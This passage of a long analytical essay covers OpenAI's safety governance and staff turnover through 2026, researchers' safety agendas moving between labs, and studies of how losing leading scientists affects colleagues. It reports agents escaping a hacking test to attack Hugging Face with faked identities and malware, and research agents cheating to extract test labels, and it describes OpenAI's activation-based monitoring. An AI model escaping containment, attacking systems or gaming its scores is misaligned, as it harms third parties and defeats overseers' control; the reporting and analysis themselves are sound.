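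OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case that resembles what happened in 2026. In it, the Preparedness team finds a better way to prompt a model, forecasts that the next model will reach critical cyber risk within six months, and asks for an urgent review. The advisory group and the chief executive agree with the forecast, and the company stops training the new model until it has adequate safeguards.

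### From Mądry to Candela

OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from Preparedness to AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement, days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns. A former senior employee, quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, his influence was partly personal and would not have passed to a successor with the job.

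OpenAI quickly appointed Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to the post, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Testing continued under Candela. OpenAI's safety reports on its o1 model and on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, date from his time in the post and include tests for the risks in the framework.

Candela gave up the post in March 2025 and joined a team working on healthcare applications, calling himself an "intern". He explained that years of management had taken him away from coding. He did not publicly mention any dispute over safety, so his exit is a better test of how far the safety work depended on its leader than a resignation in protest would be.

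OpenAI did not replace him at first. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the Preparedness work and that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had still described a dedicated preparedness team in an update on its voluntary commitments.

OpenAI's safety standards showed signs of slipping that spring. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Candela had been gone for only about three weeks, too short a time for his departure to explain the cut. In April OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. But in February, while Candela was still in charge, it had released its deep research tool weeks before the safety report on it. The company insisted that its practices remained rigorous, but if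 they were getting worse, having a dedicated head had not prevented it.

### What the 2025 revision changed

OpenAI published a second version of the rules on 15 April 2025, hours after Obsolete asked about Candela's move. The spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer assigns preparedness work to a Preparedness team. Staff must write a Capabilities Report on each model the framework covers and, where safeguards are necessary, a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group. The change made it easier to continue the work without a head of Preparedness, but outsiders no longer knew which team to hold responsible.

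| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The Preparedness team | No named team | Easier to reassign, harder to check |
| Information for the board | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask | A view of the process, and reports on request | Weaker |
| Tracked risks | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Narrower |
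| Critical cyber capability | Can attack all software projects | Can attack many hardened critical systems | Stronger, because a model reaches it sooner |
| Misaligned models | One brief requirement at the critical level | A separate set of safeguards, including for some internal use | Stronger |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it necessary and it is available | Weaker |
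| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority | Weaker |
| Rivals with fewer safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under conditions | Weaker |

The conditions in the last row are fairly strict. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

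In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented its revised framework as a sharper focus on particular risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but called the rules "totally inadequate" because they were too vague about how reliable the safeguards had to be. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and needed a response from society as a whole. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that this did not excuse the company from tracking a model that might persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that the company had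 quietly abandoned a promise to test models specially trained for dangerous tasks.

The revision came after Candela left, but he had helped to write it, and some parts were stricter than before. It relies heavily on judgement, because OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether it has done so. The group's members therefore matter more than they would under a rule with fixed numbers.

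### Ten months without a head of Preparedness

The best evidence that the duty survived comes from June 2025, when OpenAI had no head of Preparedness. Its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, the level at which they could help a novice make a known biological weapon. No public disaster had forced the company to act, but it responded by strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and adding security controls, as it recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

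However, the work still had a leader in Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years and had chaired the Safety Advisory Group since about February 2025. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. The work may have depended on her as much as it had once depended on Mądry or Candela. Because the duty was in writing, OpenAI could assign it to someone else, but it still needed someone able to carry it out.

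OpenAI evidently wanted a dedicated head as well, since it advertised the post in December 2025. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere", according to a Wired article that thezvi quotes.

### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

Scandinaro held the post for about five months before he moved to work on AI that improves itself. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

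The two accounts agree that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among different senior people, and that the work continued. No one disputes that Scandinaro had moved to another job at the company. The accounts disagree about whether the people doing the work still counted as a team. Micah Carroll, who heads preparedness for self-improving AI, said that the group working on this and on misalignment was doing "more urgent work than ever". thezvi took this as good evidence that reports of the team's end were exaggerated. Carroll's statement is good evidence about Carroll's own subject, but weaker evidence about biology or cybersecurity.

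It matters who puts the findings together, because a result from the cyber tests can change how far staff should trust the biology tests. According to OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. Scandinaro's only job was Preparedness, whereas Jain also had to run the rest of Safety Systems.

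### Safety Systems under three heads

Lilian Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, and Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems. He had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst. The Next Web reports that he worked on model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and evaluations for Preparedness. Safety Systems therefore already did part of the Preparedness work, which may be one reason that work could continue while nobody held the Preparedness post.

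In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, until then the head of alignment, and Heidecke left. Mark Chen, the research chief, wanted to involve safety staff earlier in decisions, which is a reason to merge the teams but does not explain why Heidecke left. Chen's memo to staff covered both the merger and the departure, so it is unclear whether Heidecke left because his post had lost independence or whether his departure made the merger easier. Either way, his successor would report to the vice-president of research and safety.

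Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before. By 18 August the company's spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". That is the latest known description of Jain's post from OpenAI, which did not announce a permanent appointment. The leaders of the Preparedness work also reported to Jain, so Jain now had responsibilities that OpenAI had previously divided between two people.

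OpenAI had treated the posts as separate only a few months earlier. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law, lists both the head of Safety Systems and the head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. It also lists the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the chief information security officer, so others can still propose changes when either post is vacant.

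### The two committees

The Safety Advisory Group has been part of OpenAI's written framework since the first version. Members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI's leadership may renew, and the company expects the chair to rotate. Frequent turnover should make handovers routine. But leadership also chooses the chair, and someone who delays an important launch might not get another term. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to consult the board about these appointments, but it left this out of the 2025 version.

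Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, Axios reports. Her year as chair should have ended about five months earlier, so someone else may already have taken over. Neither version of the framework names the group's members, so the published rules don't show whether the chair rotated as planned or whether the company lost its chair in the same month that Heidecke left.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has changed even more. OpenAI created it in May 2024, the month it closed Superalignment. Its members included Altman, other directors and five senior employees: Mądry, Weng, Schulman, Pachocki and Matt Knight, the head of security. Of those five, only Pachocki and Knight were still in the same or similar jobs by April 2025, according to Obsolete.

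The turnover was not necessarily harmful. In September 2024 Kolter became the committee's chair and Altman left it, so the chief executive was no longer helping to review his own decisions. Kolter was still chair when he testified in 2026, after OpenAI had twice changed its head of Preparedness, so the committee has provided some continuity in board-level oversight. But it relies on staff for information, and after the 2025 revision they no longer had to send the board a monthly report on catastrophic risks.

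### The slowdown of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They had worked together for months, faked identities and planted malicious software, according to The Next Web. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored every test in which models used tools. Scandinaro and Heidecke both held their safety posts during at least part of this period, so filling them had not been enough to prevent the attack or catch it early.

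On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in another model, Astra, which it was preparing for release. A model has Critical capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Axios was the first news outlet to report the announcement, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

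OpenAI described the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The table lists the slowdown's main steps separately because they had different causes.

| Step | Timing | Reason OpenAI gave | Did the 2025 framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face attack | The attack | No specific rule |
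| Pause reinforcement learning on models meant for release | For two weeks, following the attack | Secure the research environment and extend monitoring | No specific rule |
| Pause Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | From 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Yes, at least this much |
| Hold back the largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment | Unclear |
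| Monitor all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Stronger safeguards, but not this one in particular |

The Astra decision is the best evidence that the rules worked without a dedicated head. OpenAI had written the threshold 16 months earlier, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company reached its conclusion after a few days of evaluations and announced it the next day. It also acted before it was certain, following a practice it had described in May of sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise.

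This process was still less orderly than the hypothetical case from 2023, in which a dedicated team saw the danger coming six months ahead. OpenAI described its real conclusion as the result of evaluations "over the past few days". Staff may have made earlier forecasts that the company did not publish, but the rules no longer required the monthly reports that would have contained them, and in August OpenAI no longer had a full-time head of Preparedness to insist on those reports.

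The two-week training pause looks much more like a response to the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused the training after the attack to make its systems more secure. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements can be true if the attack exposed problems that OpenAI would have had to fix anyway. The company also had an incident response plan, so some of the immediate steps may have followed a written procedure outside the Preparedness Framework.

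OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to stop. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, saw the pause as self-interested, because nobody wants to train models that hack their way out and create legal liability. thezvi agreed that the incentives mattered but thought OpenAI deserved some credit. The company reported that the slowdown came at "great cost" and delayed research, and experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

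### How much the rules left to judgement

For a model with Critical cyber capability, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The 2025 document gave detailed examples only for the lower, High standard. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the Critical standard. It instead introduced stricter controls and allowed work that met them to continue, which fits a looser reading in which the new controls were the standard.

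OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still planning that update in August 2026. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical under the 2025 threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

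The company did publish evidence for its decision. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework did not specify what results would be good enough for a Critical model, so the people in charge had to decide.

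OpenAI has not said who they were. It mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee in its three August and September accounts of the slowdown. Wired reported that Glaese was the most prominent of the new safety leaders handling the response and worked closely with Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer. The company had no dedicated head of Preparedness, but very senior people were giving the problem their attention.

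August is a poor test of what happens in ordinary times, because Altman and Pachocki were themselves arguing for caution after the Hugging Face attack. June 2025 is a clearer example of the rules working without a head of Preparedness or a public incident, but OpenAI did not announce then that it was holding back a major training run. The rules alone have not yet led the company to accept a delay on that scale.

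One of the new procedures, OpenAI's monitoring system, depends less on senior people. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff in safety, security and research, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models it monitors. This is a different quantity from the 20 percent OpenAI promised Superalignment, but it is also a continuing use of compute that executives could later cut.

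In November it was still unclear whether OpenAI would make such procedures part of a new Preparedness Framework. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers the research stage as well as release, with sections on containing models during research and monitoring them inside the company.

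David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches, also left OpenAI that autumn, after three and a half years. He argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed its culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His criticism raised doubts about how much a better framework could achieve. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. On 26 October, about three weeks after news of his exit, it published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the one on Astra. The reporting had continued without him, but his complaint was about how much time and care the company allowed for it.

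## Agendas that moved with their leads

Research is easier to move between companies than safety reports, which stay with the company whose models they describe. A lead who changes employers can take the definition of a problem, any published methods and a reputation that helps with hiring. Former colleagues sometimes follow. The old lab keeps its models, private code, unpublished results and compute, and still decides when to release a model.

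### Olah and Irving

Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. In March of that year he, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and others published *Zoom In*, which proposed explaining neural networks by tracing small groups of connected neurons, called circuits. In the image-recognition network they used for their examples, one neuron detected cars by combining signals from neurons that responded to windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. Google had designed this network and anyone could download it, so Olah didn't need OpenAI's models to continue.

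Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. By December his team had applied his approach to very small language models and found "induction heads", components that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. Neel Nanda worked on that research before he went to Google DeepMind, so Olah's approach also spread through a junior colleague.

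Some of Olah's collaborators stayed at OpenAI. Two of them, Cammarata and Goh, helped write a May 2023 study that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in the older GPT-2. That October, Anthropic published influential results on sparse autoencoders, and OpenAI's paper on applying them to GPT-4 followed eight months later. OpenAI could build on its former researchers' work because they had published it.

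The debate agenda moved twice. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers they could not check alone. Each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge can follow one disputed line instead of checking everything. In theory, a judge with limited time who works alone can check problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once somebody supplies them. With perfect debaters, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. In a small experiment, a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

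Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019. Research on debate continued at OpenAI for about a year, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness in the method. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. The honest debater then knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge why.

Irving kept working on the theory of debate at his next two employers. At DeepMind in 2023, he and two colleagues designed a version in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a much more powerful opponent. He joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2024, and in 2025 he and the same colleagues published a debate method meant to fix the weakness Barnes had described. One AI system breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be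 true. The method works in theory only if small errors in these estimates don't change the final answer much.

Google DeepMind's safety team kept debate as its main approach to oversight after Irving left, but OpenAI published little more on it after Irving, Christiano and Barnes had all left. Irving's current employer tests frontier models but does not train them, so a company would have to adopt his methods before they could affect a product.

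### Leike's three topics at Anthropic

Leike announced on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after resigning from OpenAI, that he had joined Anthropic. In a post quoted by Mobile World Live, he wrote that he was joining "to continue the super alignment mission" and that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. These three topics had also been Superalignment's main lines of research.

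Anthropic was already working on part of this agenda and had published a paper on scalable oversight in November 2022. Data Phoenix, citing another report, said the company's existing researchers on the subject would work under Leike, who would report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who was first author on OpenAI's prover-verifier paper, also moved to Anthropic and worked with Leike there.

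Anthropic's Alignment Science team lists more than 60 posts from June 2024 to July 2026. The table compares these posts and an August 2026 study with the three topics.

| Topic named in May 2024 | Published work | State of the topic by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | No post with the term in its title | Little progress on the hardest tasks, according to Leike |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | One study carried out by Claude agents, and two posts on drawing out a model's skills without human labels | High scores on small models, no clear gain on a large one |
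| Automated alignment research | Agents that audit models, an agent that repairs safety failures, and two studies of automated researchers | The most active of the three |

Most of the list covers other subjects, including models that pretend to share their trainers' aims, defences against jailbreaks, and ways to find a model's hidden objective. Many of these projects would probably have gone ahead without Leike, since the team was already working on deceptive models when he arrived.

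Leike's team worked on scalable oversight in 2025, though an outsider who had only the publication list could easily have concluded that he had dropped the subject. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post, Leike wrote that the team had spent much of the year on oversight of hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear way to mark an answer right or wrong. They had not made much progress and did not really know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so AI help with reasoning made little difference.

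In the same post, Leike argued that automated alignment research could go ahead anyway, because researchers had found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong generalization. He also repeated the idea behind his 2022 "minimal viable product", that people only need to build an automated researcher they can trust. He added that they should be able to check its work because it would be in their own field.

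One reader replied that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Automated researchers that all run on one model, or a few closely related ones, may share blind spots. They also make small judgements in every piece of code and every chart, so nobody could check them all.

### Claude agents as alignment researchers

Leike's team tested his idea on the problem that Burns and Sutskever had begun working on at OpenAI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu, Leike, Kirchner and a fifth author used nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to look for better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels.

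The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. Both were models from Alibaba's openly available Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, a kind of task on which OpenAI's original methods had done especially badly. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment. It could propose ideas, run experiments, read the other agents' findings on a shared forum and send predictions to a separate computer, which returned a score. The agents never received the correct labels directly.

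Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the performance gap on the measure from the original OpenAI paper. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. The two people had also been adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And the agents did better when the researchers gave each of them a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, which lends some support to the reader's worry about shared blind spots.

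Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and computer code. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on code. They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had scored 0.78, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They had tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's own judgements, and suspected that it had not worked well enough.

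The agents also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. For example, an agent could change its answer to one test question, resubmit everything and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, agents ignored the weak teacher and ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Limits on submissions stopped the cheating only when they were extremely strict.

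Wen and colleagues could still understand all the agents' ideas, but they expected that to become harder if researchers rewarded agents only for results. They suggested training agents to write legibly, which Kirchner had studied at OpenAI with prover-verifier games.

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was closer to the work of aligning real products. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents had to improve a small model's scores on public tests without making it less capable. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

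For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the six people who worked on that problem closed 20 percent. But Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The people also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. This time, starting the agents from human ideas did not help.

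Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is a much better result on a large model than in the April study, but the problem was easier because public tests already existed for these failures. A system much smarter than people might fail in ways that nobody has yet thought to test. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

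### Leike, Hubinger and the direction of the team

According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger was leading alignment science at Anthropic by September 2026. The change seems to have been recent, as his forum profile still called him Head of Alignment Stress-Testing in February, a job that involved looking for ways safety training and tests could fail. In late 2025, *Jan Leike*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, described Leike as co-leading the Alignment Science team. He may have handed over the role, or he and Hubinger may have shared it. The latest clear sign of Leike's work with the team is the April study.

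Hubinger is more pessimistic in public than Leike. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), posted under his username, he wrote that current models were mostly well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones. Two months later, Leike said he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

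Leike and Hubinger disagree less than these statements suggest. Leike had also written that aligning superintelligence was an unsolved problem, and Hubinger had thanked him for comments on the earlier post. Their research interests overlapped too, since Hubinger listed work on AI agents that audit other models among his main projects.

There is no sign yet that the change of lead ended Leike's agenda. The August study continued his work on automated research without him as an author, and it cited his and Sutskever's 2023 announcement. Two of its three authors, Wen and Kirchner, had worked on the April study. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* described a team that trains Claude to be helpful and honest, develops its character, tests its behaviour and builds ways to oversee it. This work is closer to current products than the three topics of May 2024, but the team was already moving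 in that direction when Leike co-led it. In January he had given progress on current models as the reason an automated researcher was "in sight".

The team has also lost people. Joe Benton, who also co-wrote the April study, left in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation founded by Barnes that evaluates the safety of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He named Hubinger as his former manager but did not complain about him or the research. A new head with the same agenda would not have removed Benton's reason for leaving.

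### Schulman and Sutskever

Schulman took much less of an agenda with him. He left Anthropic after about six months and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, the company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. At its launch in February 2025, the company promised to prevent misuse of its models and to share code and data that would help outsiders study alignment. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets anyone who trains models, including safety researchers, adapt open ones without managing the computers themselves.

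Schulman did keep one interest through both moves. He had helped create OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and he later co-wrote a study of such documents with Anthropic researchers. The study, published in October 2025, tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 questions involving conflicts between values, and found thousands of cases in which the written rules for the models were contradictory or unclear. But this was a single project, and his work at Thinking Machines has mostly concerned efficient ways to train models.

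Sutskever continued to pursue safe superintelligence after leaving OpenAI but published no plan for achieving it. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they announced that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only product. They wanted to protect their research from commercial pressure, which had been among Leike's complaints about OpenAI. Investors had valued the company at $32 billion by April 2025. Gross left that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive.

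By the end of 2025 Safe Superintelligence had not released a product or a detailed account of its safety research. In a November 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that models generalise far worse than people do, and that this was a fundamental problem. He had raised a similar question at OpenAI, where it led to the weak-to-strong experiments. He also said he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do. Sutskever may well be pursuing the same research as before, but other labs can't use or check it while it is secret.

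### Brundage's institute

Brundage had left OpenAI wanting more independence and freedom to publish. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. It had raised $7.5 million by then. AVERI works on what auditors should check, how much access they need and why companies might agree to let them in, but it does not carry out audits itself.

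At its launch, Brundage and many co-authors published a proposal with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, outsiders run some tests with limited access, much as they already do for several companies. The highest level would be reliable enough to support an international treaty, so auditors would have to be able to detect deliberate deception by the company. They would examine how the models behave, how the company makes decisions and how it protects its models, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company stores it carelessly.

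AVERI continues part of Brundage's work at OpenAI, where his teams had started the programme for outside testers. But he gave up the access he had as an adviser inside the company, when he could speak to executives about unreleased models. An auditor sees only what a company agrees to show or what the law makes it disclose. But AVERI can publish criticism without OpenAI's permission and work on standards for every frontier company, which OpenAI's AGI Readiness team could not have done, however well the company treated it.

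### What the old lab loses

Brundage, Irving and Leike all found somewhere to continue their work, which is the best argument that the field loses little when a lead moves. Leike's move probably even helped research on weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI had not visibly continued. That research was also easy to move, since the main April experiment needed nothing that OpenAI owned. Anthropic has since released the code for its automated researchers, and OpenAI's staff could use it.

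However, published research helps the old lab only if someone there wants to use it. Leike can publish a better method from Anthropic, but he can no longer ask OpenAI's executives for the compute to apply it or urge them to delay a launch. Published papers also cannot replace everything a team knows about its own company's models. OpenAI continued to build frontier models after its safety leads left, and any danger from those models depends on the work done on them, even if research elsewhere is going well.

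It is hard to show that OpenAI's models became less safe because Leike left. Anthropic's weak-to-strong method brought no clear improvement to Claude Sonnet 4, so OpenAI does not appear to have missed a ready-to-use technique. Losing someone who argued for safety inside the company may matter more, but it leaves less evidence. The argument that the field loses little when leaders move is therefore strongest for published research and weakest for decisions about particular models. It is also weak for Sutskever, whose research nobody outside his company can use.

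Labs can recover a little of this influence by testing one another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in the summer of 2025, and each published its findings. Researchers at Anthropic, which Leike had joined after leaving OpenAI, could therefore examine OpenAI's models and report the faults they found. But the exercise was voluntary, and the models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their release.

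## What other research groups lose when a leading member goes

Economists have measured how losing a leading colleague affects researchers in universities and companies. They have thousands of cases to study, while AI labs offer only a handful. Their best evidence comes from deaths and forced dismissals, because the effect of a resignation is hard to separate from the reasons for it.

### Why resignations are poor evidence

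People may resign because support for their work has already fallen, as Leike did at OpenAI. Suppose a company gradually cuts a team's compute, and the team publishes ten papers in the first year, eight in the second and six in the third. The lead then resigns, and the team publishes four papers the next year and two the year after. Output fell by two papers a year both before and after the resignation, so the resignation may have made no difference. Someone who compared only the averages, eight papers a year before and three after, would attribute a loss of five papers a year to it.

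Sudden deaths reduce this problem because they rarely have anything to do with how well a person's research was going. Forced dismissals also reduce it if whoever ordered them had motives unrelated to the research.

After a leading member goes, output can change for other reasons, such as researchers growing older or subjects going out of fashion. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of eminent life scientists who had died. Publishing in those fields peaked about two years before the death and then declined. Similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive followed the same pattern, with a slightly steeper decline, so the deaths don't appear to explain the decline.

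Researchers therefore use a matched control group. For each person who lost a colleague, they find someone of similar career age and past output who did not, and assign that person the same date of loss. The estimated effect is the change among people who lost a colleague minus the change among the controls. In the invented example, the control might be a similar team that suffered the same cuts but kept its lead, and published ten, eight, six, five and four papers. Its average fell by 3.5 papers a year. The team that lost its lead fell by five, so the resignation would account for only 1.5 of that drop. This assumes that the two teams would otherwise have followed the same path. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the paths matched before the loss.

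### What close collaborators lose

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They excluded another 136 whose colleagues could have prepared for the death. They tracked the publications of 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors at US medical schools, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

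The co-authors' output fell by 8.8 percent after the death, or by 8.2 percent when Azoulay and colleagues added matched controls. As a check, they randomly assigned the controls made-up dates of loss and found no effect.

The loss grew slowly, becoming statistically significant only after three or four years, and the co-authors never recovered. Grief would probably have had a faster and shorter effect. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the co-authors took some years to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would not have needed a new grant until then.

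Losing a working partner doesn't fully explain the decline either. On average, the star and co-author had last published together nine years earlier, and co-authors also published about 5 percent fewer papers without the star. Co-authors didn't do significantly worse if the star had connections to the panels that awarded federal grants, which counts against the idea that stars mainly helped their co-authors get funding. Research topic mattered more, with an estimated loss of about 17 percent for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's and between 6 and 7 percent for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

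Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, studied more ordinary careers, many of them in companies. They used tax and patent records to find 4,714 US inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each with a living inventor born in the same year with the same number of patent applications. They compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. Eight years after the death, the first group earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15 percent.

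Here the working relationship mattered. The loss was larger for inventors who had worked with the dead person recently, over a longer period or on a larger share of their patents. Their patent output fell by about 9 percent on average over the years after the death, but patents without the dead partner fell by only about 3 percent, so most of the decline was in work the two would have done together.

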